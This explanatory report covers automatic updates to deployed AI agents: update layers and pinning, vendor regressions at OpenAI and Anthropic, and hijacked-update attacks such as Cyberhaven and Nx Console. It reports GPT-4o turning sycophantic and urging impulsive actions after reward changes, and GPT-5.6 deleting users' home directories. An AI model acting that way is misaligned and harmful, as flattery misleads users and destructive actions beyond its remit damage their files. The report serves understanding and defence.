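# Automatic updates to deployed AI agents: fast patching, version pinning and control of the fleet

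## What is an update channel, and which parts of an agent can it change?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and a surrounding program carries it out, for example by editing a file or running a command. Vendors keep changing agents after customers install them, closing security holes, swapping in newer models and rewording instructions. Most of these changes arrive without the customer's approval. An update channel is any route by which someone outside the installation can change what an agent runs, reads or calls. A fleet is all the copies that take updates from one source. A change at the source can reach the whole fleet within hours, or almost at once if the changed part is on the vendor's servers.

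Suppose a programmer uses Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on an office laptop and leaves every setting at its default for a month. VS Code will go through about four releases, because a new one comes out every week, according to Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments*. The editor's extensions update on a separate schedule, and Claude Code downloads new versions of itself. The model name that the agent requests may come to refer to a newer model. Anthropic may change the servers that run the model or the filters that screen its work. The employer may send settings that the programmer cannot override. Any outside tool that the agent calls over the network can change on its owner's server without changing any file on the laptop.

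### The layers of an agent

The lowest layer of an agent is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a given input. For most commercial agents, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer's software only specifies which model to use.

The serving system sits between a model's name and its weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists among its parts a request router, sampling logic (which picks each piece of text from the probabilities the model computes) and safety classifiers. A fault in this system looks to the customer like a worse model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to its *Changelog*, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The models' names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who send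 images to rerun their evaluations, which implies that the product had changed.

Anthropic's list includes safety filters in the serving system, but they are worth treating as a separate layer because they can halt an agent. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that looks for signs of misalignment while an agent works and can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. If OpenAI tightened that check, a long job that used to finish could stop halfway.

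The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the vendor or deployer places before the user's input. It can ship with the installed software. For example, a new version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restored an earlier review prompt in July 2026 after a regression, according to *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (2026) in the newsletter highlearningrate. If the vendor hosts the whole agent, it can change the prompt without sending anything to the customer's machine.

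Default settings are an easily overlooked part of an agent that an update can change. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a higher reasoning effort gives the agent more than extra thinking time. The agent also tends to open more files, check more of its work and carry on for longer before it consults the user. If a vendor lowers the default effort, every agent whose owner never chose a level will therefore do less checking. Changes to defaults can also affect costs. On 30 October OpenAI switched its Agents API, a service for building agents, to background compaction by default. Compaction condenses a long conversation to fit into the model's input, and OpenAI warned that doing this in the background may use more tokens, the units of text by which it charges.

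The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, context and tools and carries out its actions. Claude Code's harness is mostly the program on the laptop, and it changes fast. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists releases on 17 and 18 April 2026, the second of which fixed a crash in a dialog that asks for permission to use a tool. In the Agents API, OpenAI runs the Codex harness for its customers, so they have no installed version to keep.

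Remote switches turn features on or off in software that is already installed. Anthropic is gradually giving some Windows users of Claude Code an additional tool for running commands, PowerShell, so two colleagues with the same version may have agents with different tools. A local setting overrides this switch. Employers can also control features remotely. According to Neowin's *Microsoft updates Visual Studio Code with easier language model discovery*, administrators can send settings for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, through their company's device management system, and users cannot override them locally. GitHub (2026) added a settings file that serves the same purpose on machines outside device management.

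Other parts of an agent come from third parties. In February 2026, Microsoft added agent plugins to VS Code (Microsoft, 2026), which are bundles of skills (written instructions for a kind of task), tools, and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work). Users install them from the same panel as ordinary extensions. Microsoft warns in *Extension Marketplace* that an extension has the same permissions as VS Code. Its publisher can therefore ship an update that does anything on the user's laptop that VS Code could do.

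The table applies when the model runs on its provider's servers. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls the items in the first two rows itself.

| Layer | Who controls it | Where the change happens | Can the customer see it? | Can the customer pin it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider | Provider's servers | Yes, if the name changes; an alias can move under the same name | Yes, by naming a snapshot, until the provider retires it |
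| Serving system | Model provider | Provider's servers | Seldom, apart from an occasional changelog entry | No |
| System prompt | Agent vendor; the deployer can often add to it | User's machine if the prompt ships with the client, otherwise vendor's servers | In part | Only a prompt that ships with the client, by pinning the client |
| Default settings | Agent vendor or employer | Either side | Often, in release notes | Usually, by setting a value explicitly |
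| Harness | Agent vendor | User's machine, or vendor's servers for a hosted agent | Version number and changelog for an installed client | An installed client, yes; a hosted one, only through the settings it exposes |
| Safety filters | Model provider | Provider's servers | Mostly when a filter refuses or stops something | No |
| Remote switches | Agent vendor or employer | A server sends the value and the installed software applies it | Sometimes | Only where an override exists |
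| Third-party tools, plugins and skills | Their publishers | Either side | Version number for installed parts; little for a remote service | Installed parts, usually; a remote service, only if its owner offers fixed versions |

### How a new version reaches the machine

Most installed software pulls its updates, meaning that the copy on the machine checks a server for a newer version and downloads it. In a push update, the sender starts the process, as when an IT department installs an approved build on every laptop. Changes on a vendor's server need neither a pull nor a push, because the new system handles the next request.

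Chrome extensions are a simple example of the pull method. An extension's manifest, the file that describes it, can contain an update address. According to Google's *Auto update*, the browser fetches a list of current versions from that address every few hours. Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle* adds that Chrome also checks at startup, and that it installs an update only while the extension is idle. If an extension is never idle, the update waits until the browser restarts. The publisher can shorten that wait by programming the extension to detect that an update is ready and reload itself. Administrators can force an extension onto employees' browsers, pin it at one version, or make Chrome fetch it from the company's own server. If a new version of an extension requires a newer Chrome than the user has, Chrome stops updating the extension and gives no notice.

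VS Code also checks for extension updates and installs them automatically, but it now waits before installing them. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reported that the delay began at two hours on 3 June 2026 and exempted trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. The default has since risen to 12 hours. Users can change the delay or set it to zero, and clicking "Update" skips it. Extensions installed from a file do not update automatically unless the user turns that on.

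Claude Code checks for updates at startup and periodically while it runs. It downloads a new version in the background and switches to it at the next start. Anthropic offers a "latest" channel, which is the default, and a "stable" one that runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. An organisation can set minimum and maximum versions, and the program won't start if its version is outside that range. The organisation can also turn off updates with one of two settings. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops only the background check, so users can still update by hand, while `DISABLE_UPDATES` blocks both. Copies installed through most package managers do not update themselves by default.

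Anthropic signs a list of checksums for each release, so a customer can confirm that a download is the file Anthropic issued. The signature does not show that the release works well.

Auggie, a coding agent from Augment Code, upgrades at startup without prompting in interactive use, according to Augment Code's *Automatic Updates*. The agent OpenClaw has a slow channel that can announce new versions but never applies them automatically, according to its *Release channels* page.

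### Snapshots and aliases

A model's name works differently, since the customer downloads nothing. A snapshot is a name for one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version, and some providers do this routinely. The auto-updated alias described in Google Cloud's *Model versions* always points to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI introduced the name `chat-latest` on 28 May 2026 and changed the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI's changelog calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, though it behaves as an alias, and recommends other models for production use.

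Snapshots and aliases are hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic used to date its snapshot names, so `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` was a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent one. It dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like one of the older aliases but is a snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that it is an alias a common misconception. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but lists only the undated name `gpt-6-astra`.

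The agent may also have its own aliases. In Claude Code, `best` selects Anthropic's Fable model if the account has access to it, and otherwise the model behind the `opus` alias. The models behind these aliases change over time, so customers who want a fixed model have to enter its full name or set it in an environment variable, as Anthropic advises.

A snapshot also has an end date. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove three older image models from its API, and its *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date as 1 December.

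### Why a pinned model name does not pin the agent

Pinning means fixing a component at a chosen version until its operator decides to change it. A customer can pin a model by its snapshot, and Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, and Anthropic says that changes to it occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model begins to act differently.

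Customers cannot easily check what has changed in an agent. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on a series of Claude models. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because they used the web interface, which shows no fixed version identifier, and identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed anyway. They acknowledge that a customer cannot tell from outside whether a different result comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in serving or randomness.

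The layers above the model can also change independently of it. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that changes to default effort, context handling and the system prompt made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, while the API was unaffected. When the model and the layers above it change together, their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times faster, but OpenAI had updated the Codex harness alongside the model, and the figure covers both changes. For this reason, highlearningrate recommends recording the harness, prompts, context policy, reasoning effort, routing, and tool and review policies with every test result.

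A customer cannot always freeze one layer while updating another. Claude Opus 4.8 requires version 2.1.154 of Claude Code or later, so an organisation that freezes the client will eventually be unable to use newer models. If a company's Copilot settings require a newer version of VS Code, the AI features can stay unavailable until the IT department deploys it. Even if an organisation pins the model's full name, the client version, the effort level and the installed plugins, other people can still change the agent's serving system, safety filters and remote tools.

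The same exposure let OpenAI fix the image bug for every customer of two models with a change on its own side, without anyone having to install anything. A faulty change sent the same way would have reached all of those customers before any of them could test it, and an attacker who gained control of the route would have had the same reach. With any automatic update, the faster a vendor can repair the whole fleet, the more damage one bad change can do before anyone stops it. Delaying updates holds back repairs as well as faults, unless someone can tell which is which before they arrive.

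## How have vendors' own updates made deployed AI systems worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic test their updates before release, but in the cases they have described most fully, the tests mostly looked good and the updates still made the systems worse. Customers then used the worse versions for anywhere from a few days to more than a month. Most of the detail comes from the two companies' own accounts, which are good evidence of what changed and when, but much weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

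### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch.

Each of these updates involved further training. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different things, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

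For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

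OpenAI's checks before launch did not measure any of this. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

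OpenAI asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to each new model, an exercise it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

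The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups as part of the test, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well whether or not its answers had improved. Adding more users to the test would not have removed this bias.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the bad behaviour because new instructions take effect without a new model. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

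This regression was easier to reverse than most because there was only one recent update to suspect, staff were already watching it, and the earlier model was still available.

### Worse answers from unchanged models

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the decline to three faults in the serving system rather than to the model's weights.

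The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming option with much longer inputs, up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same one for the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was much lower for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

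The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to text that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in it, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was a regression caused by a repair. To generate each piece of text, the serving system finds the most probable candidates, which requires comparing numbers across the many chips the model is spread over. Some steps stored those numbers with 16 bits and others with 32, so they could rank different candidates first, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped altogether. Anthropic had patched one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the old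 patch. Removing the patch exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

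Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before such changes, and deploys to a small group of servers first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the end result may miss it. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change.

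Anthropic wrote on its status page on 9 September that the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). That was accurate for most of the month. But an agent makes many requests per job, and one bad answer can spoil the rest of the work, so the share of users affected was a better measure for Claude Code than the share of requests.

That autumn OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex, and its findings suggest that updates aren't behind every complaint. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that a team of engineers working on the problem full time had found no single large cause. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Their tests ruled out two months of prompt changes as a cause.

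Some of the decline came from how people were using the product. More sessions were running long enough to need compaction, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users were also connecting more tools. A customer who sees the agent getting worse for these reasons cannot tell that the vendor's last update did not cause the decline.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

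After the serving faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The next regressions came from the software built on top of the model, and affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork.

In the first change, on 4 March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It had set the default to high when it put Claude Opus 4.6 into the program in February, but some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks with much less waiting, and it used up less of each customer's allowance. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the program.

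Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April the company restored the higher default. Its tests had been right about the loss, but it had wrongly assumed that users would accept it in return for speed. The episode also shows that notices do little to counter a change of default, since most users kept the vendor's choice even though anyone could have switched back in seconds on 4 March.

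The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also caches recent input, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, the cache has expired and the next request costs more anyway, so Anthropic's engineers decided to clear old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of text to reprocess.

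On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was intended to save customers money. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the new version discarded all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later request. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude Code repeated itself, seemed to forget things and chose odd tools. The repeated clearing also made later requests miss the cache, which probably cost customers money. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some customers reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

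OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives a rough idea of how much lost reasoning can matter. On a series of puzzles, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high, with about a sixth of the output, when the harness kept earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. The experiment combined two settings on one kind of task, so it doesn't show how much performance Claude Code lost, but it makes the users' complaints easy to believe.

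The third change was a new line in the system prompt. Anthropic had spent several weeks preparing Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed Anthropic's evaluations and shipped with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

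### Why the causes were hard to find

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March and fixed the last cause on 20 April. The timing of the changes explains much of the delay. Until 26 March, only the lower default effort was in force. For the next 12 days the reasoning bug was active too, but only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. When Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, people with long-running sessions still had a forgetful agent, so they can't have noticed much improvement. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it introduced the length limit, together with a new model that gave users another reason to expect different behaviour.

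Two colleagues comparing notes in late March could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Anthropic describes the overall effect as "broad, inconsistent degradation", which it could not at first distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, the API, and the feature that lets the model reason at length, so a reviewer who read the code for only one of them could easily miss it. It also appeared only after an hour of idleness, and few tests include such a long wait. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with the relevant code from all the repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

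Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code themselves, which should have been the best protection, but many of them were using a version for testing new features. A staff-only experiment on Anthropic's servers made the problem harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public build. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

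OpenAI had run into the same problem the previous autumn. During the Codex investigation, it moved all internal use to the setup customers had, removed more than 60 remote switches and planned to remove another 80. Each switch can double the number of possible configurations, so when a vendor has dozens of them, none of its employees may be running the same agent as a given customer.

### The Codex reversals of July 2026

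OpenAI made GPT-5.6 and its three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, generally available on 9 July 2026, according to Vaughan (2026). In Codex the new model could take 372,000 tokens of input, up from 272,000 for GPT-5.5. In a 12 July post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced further changes to make Sol more efficient, with the "exact impact to be quantified and shared", and put the number of active users at 6 million.

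A day later, according to highlearningrate, OpenAI withdrew the larger input limit because it had charged customers more usage than intended. OpenAI also rolled back experiments with reasoning effort, adjusted the model's unexpectedly heavy use of multiple agents and fixed an inefficiency in automatic review. These changes were separate from the new Codex release that had just replaced the faulty review prompt. The newsletter attributed its information about the serving changes to an engineer's post on X. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the 2025 Codex complaints are much fuller, and there is no comparable record of which tests each July change had passed.

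The rollback also made Codex worse for some users. Codex makes about 95% of the limit usable, so the usable space fell from roughly 353,000 tokens to 258,000. Long jobs reached compaction sooner, and every compaction can lose a requirement the user stated earlier. Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum Group raised this risk for teams with large codebases in *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice*, though according to the article, the cut would probably make little difference to routine work such as small fixes. Vaughan listed the extra compaction and the rush of new users among the probable causes of slow responses that month. Sottiaux described the cut on X as temporary, but users were still asking for the larger limit in August.

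Customers could not avoid the cut by staying on an old version. *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026) cites a user of Codex 0.144.3 whose program received the lower limit from OpenAI's servers before the release that officially introduced it. Editing the limit on their own machines could change when Codex was set to compact the conversation, but it could not make the server accept a longer context.

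The same week, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to redefine the setting that identifies the user's home directory, where personal files are kept, so that it could use a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what an agent can touch. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for the previous model, so the reports do not prove that the new one was more dangerous. They do show that users can lose files when a vendor replaces the model inside an agent with that much access. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within a day, but restoring an earlier model would not recover deleted files.

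In September OpenAI had to repair Codex again, this time after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) lists what Sottiaux's team had found by 12 September:

- Skills that people had written for earlier models ran too often with Astra, or prevented it from checking its own work.
- An optional experiment in managing context could make the agent stop early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users before OpenAI disabled it.
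- Some misconfigured engines, part of the serving system, were measurably lowering the quality of some of the requests they handled.

The problem with skills differs from the others because the customer's files had not changed and the new model was not necessarily faulty. Instructions that helped one model worked badly with its successor. OpenAI can't test Astra against every skill its customers have written, so some regressions of this kind will appear only after release.

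### How the cases compare

Durations in the table run from the start of each release to the first fix or reversal, unless otherwise noted. For the serving faults, the tests listed are the ones Anthropic ordinarily runs.

| Update | Layer changed | Tests before release | Who noticed | Days until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model weights | Offline evaluations and an A/B test looked good; some expert testers had doubts | OpenAI, from user feedback and its own monitoring | 3 to the prompt patch, about 5 to the end of the rollback |
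| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Serving system | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, small first deployment | Users | 30 |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Serving system | As above | Users | 8 |
| Claude token-selection bug, August 2025 | Serving system | As above | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | About 10 for Haiku 3.5, about 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code lower effort, March 2026 | Default settings | Internal tests showed a slight loss that Anthropic accepted | Users | 34 |
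| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Harness | Code review, automated tests, internal use | Users | 15 |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | System prompt | Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression | Anthropic, in wider tests after users complained | 4 |
| Codex larger input limit, July 2026 | Default settings, controlled from the server | Not published | Not stated; it charged more usage than intended | About 4 |

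The vendors reversed these changes quickly because they were already watching for problems, and the seriousness of the faults had little to do with it. OpenAI caught the GPT-4o problem quickly because it was watching a single update it had just released. The length limit lasted only four days because Anthropic was already searching for the cause of earlier complaints. If Anthropic had added the same line to the prompt when it had no complaints to investigate, a 3% drop on one evaluation could have gone unnoticed for a long time, since a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance without many repeated tests.

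Users detected most of the problems, but slowly and imprecisely. They could report that something was wrong, and sometimes supply an example that engineers could reproduce, but they could not identify which layer of the system was at fault.

### What users were told, and what vendors promised

Many users complained that vendors change prompts and limits without telling them. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced its GPT-4o update because it expected the update to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail about what had changed. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models from then on and to explain their known limitations.

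OpenAI's practice with Codex in July 2026 was less consistent. The release notes for version 0.144.6 mentioned "refreshed" instructions for the three GPT-5.6 models and "corrected" input limits. nocode.tech's *OpenAI quietly shrank Codex's context window by 27%* objected to "corrected" because it made a cut of more than a quarter sound like fixing a typo. "Refreshed" is just as suspect, because it discloses that the prompt changed but not how. In OpenAI's defence, the Codex client's code is public, and developers found the new limit by reading a proposed change to it. Sottiaux had also given the reason on X several days earlier. The trade press still reported that OpenAI had published no explanation, which suggests that few customers see such posts.

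Anthropic told users about the lower default effort. But it published the wording of the length limit after removing it, in an account of the problem that mentioned no earlier notice. Advance notice of the limit might not have prevented the damage, since few people changed their effort setting when Anthropic told them about it. But it would have given customers whose agent had got worse something specific to test.

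Both companies also promised to change how they release updates. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to expert testers and planned an optional early trial for some updates. After the 2025 Codex complaints, it created a permanent team to monitor Codex's real-world performance.

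In September 2025 Anthropic promised mostly to improve how it detects problems, with more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating users' reports, and a check for unexpected characters. In April 2026 it went further and promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public build and that a new account on X would explain product decisions. As an apology, it reset usage limits for all subscribers.

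The most important of the April promises may be the hardest to apply, because someone has to recognise in advance which changes it covers. Anthropic said that any change that could trade off against intelligence would get a wider set of tests, a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the change is observed before it goes further. The lower default effort would clearly have qualified, and so would the length limit, now that Anthropic has seen how much effect a single line can have. The change that discarded Claude's reasoning might not have, because the engineers who wrote it thought it only made idle sessions cheaper to resume.

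## How do attackers use updates to reach every installation, and what stops them?

A hijacked update is a malicious version that reaches installations through a trusted channel. When OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally made their products worse, users noticed. A hijacker has every reason to keep the product working well so that nobody examines the update closely.

### One upload to the Chrome Web Store

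Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data. Its Chrome extension has deep access to their browser activity because it tracks what they put into emails, AI tools and other web applications, according to The Record's *Cyber startup employee hacked to distribute malicious Chrome extension*. On 24 December 2024 a phishing email led a Cyberhaven employee to authorise a malicious outside application. This gave the application permission to publish extensions in the Chrome Web Store, according to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*. Multi-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection were both on at the time, according to Obsidian Security's *Behind the breach*. Those measures mainly check who is logging in, and the employee who granted the permission was a genuine user.

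The attacker used the permission to publish a malicious version of the extension. Cyberhaven's chief executive wrote that the malicious code was active from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December (Ting, 2024, *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*). That is a little over 25 hours, so The Record's figure of more than 30 looks too high.

The attacker did not have to find or contact any customers. Each browser that made its routine check while the malicious version was in the store found a higher version number under the usual name and installed it. Ting confirms that the attack reached only browsers that updated automatically in that period, so a laptop that stayed shut over Christmas was not affected. Browsers check for updates every few hours, and the attacker had a whole day. The security researcher Matt Johansen, quoted by The Record,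 wrote that someone who controls an extension's distribution can "potentially push malicious code to all users instantly", though "instantly" overstates the speed.

Cyberhaven's security team noticed the malicious version at 23:54 UTC on 25 December, more than 22 hours after it appeared, and removed it from the store within an hour. The code stayed active for about two hours after that, probably because removing a package from a store does not replace the copies that browsers have already installed. Cyberhaven repaired those copies the same way the attacker had reached them, by publishing a new, clean version that browsers installed automatically. A customer who had turned off updates before Christmas would have been safe, but turning them off after receiving the malicious version would have left it in place.

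The malicious version could steal cookies and logged-in sessions, which let an attacker act as the user without a password. Cyberhaven's first findings suggested that it targeted accounts for social media advertising and AI services. Because the clean version could not undo a theft, Ting advised customers to change passwords and search their logs. Cyberhaven notified affected customers at 10:09 UTC on 26 December, but some complained that the message never arrived, went to spam or reached the wrong people, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025).

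Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm Cyberhaven hired to investigate, identified over 30 other extensions that the same campaign had potentially compromised. Together they had more than 2.6 million users, including any who never received a malicious version. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) listed 25 confirmed cases by 30 December. Several were AI assistants, such as Bard AI chat and Search Copilot AI Assistant for Chrome.

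### When the publisher changes

An attacker can also get the right to publish without stealing it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from open-source software. In one, an attacker became a maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, then added code that stole cryptocurrency. In the other, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux, spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

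Someone who examined either package before those changes would have found nothing wrong. Users approve a package or extension by name, and later versions arrive under that name no matter who publishes them. The user's check is therefore out of date as soon as the publisher changes, and the software doesn't show that this has happened.

There is less evidence about changes of ownership among code-editor extensions, but *Flawed extension scanning*, a user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a related problem. Cursor takes extensions from Open VSX, an open-source registry, whereas VS Code uses Microsoft's marketplace. According to the user, somebody else had claimed the name of one of their VS Code extensions on Open VSX, and Cursor automatically installed that person's extension, which sent data to an outside address. The report is unverified, but the risk exists wherever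 two registries let different people own the same name.

### Nx Console and GitHub

Nx Console, a VS Code extension for managing large codebases, had 2.2 million installations and a verified-publisher badge. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May 2026, someone posing as one of its maintainers uploaded a malicious version to Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX. A real maintainer withdrew it a few minutes later. It was gone from Microsoft's marketplace by 12:48, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*.

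In those 18 minutes, the editor of an employee at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, updated itself. According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the extension then stole the employee's credentials, and the attacker used them to reach GitHub's internal systems and copy about 3,800 repositories of GitHub's own code. Early reports suggested that customers' data was not affected. GitHub isolated the machine and began replacing its most important secrets the same day. A hacking group called TeamPCP claimed the breach and reportedly offered the code for sale at $95,000.

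Only a fraction of the 2.2 million installations could have updated in 18 minutes, but the attacker needed just one of those to belong to someone with access to valuable code. A larger fleet is more likely to include such a person.

The attack began with other hijacked updates. On 11 May, TeamPCP compromised packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers, and stole credentials from people who installed them. One of them was an Nx developer, and a week later the group used that developer's credentials to publish the malicious Nx Console. Hartman also lists OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI as victims whose developers had automatic updates on. However, Grafana traced its code breach to the TanStack attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

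On 19 May the group published three malicious versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package, in about 35 minutes. The same day, it used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 JavaScript packages.

### The altered Claude Code extension

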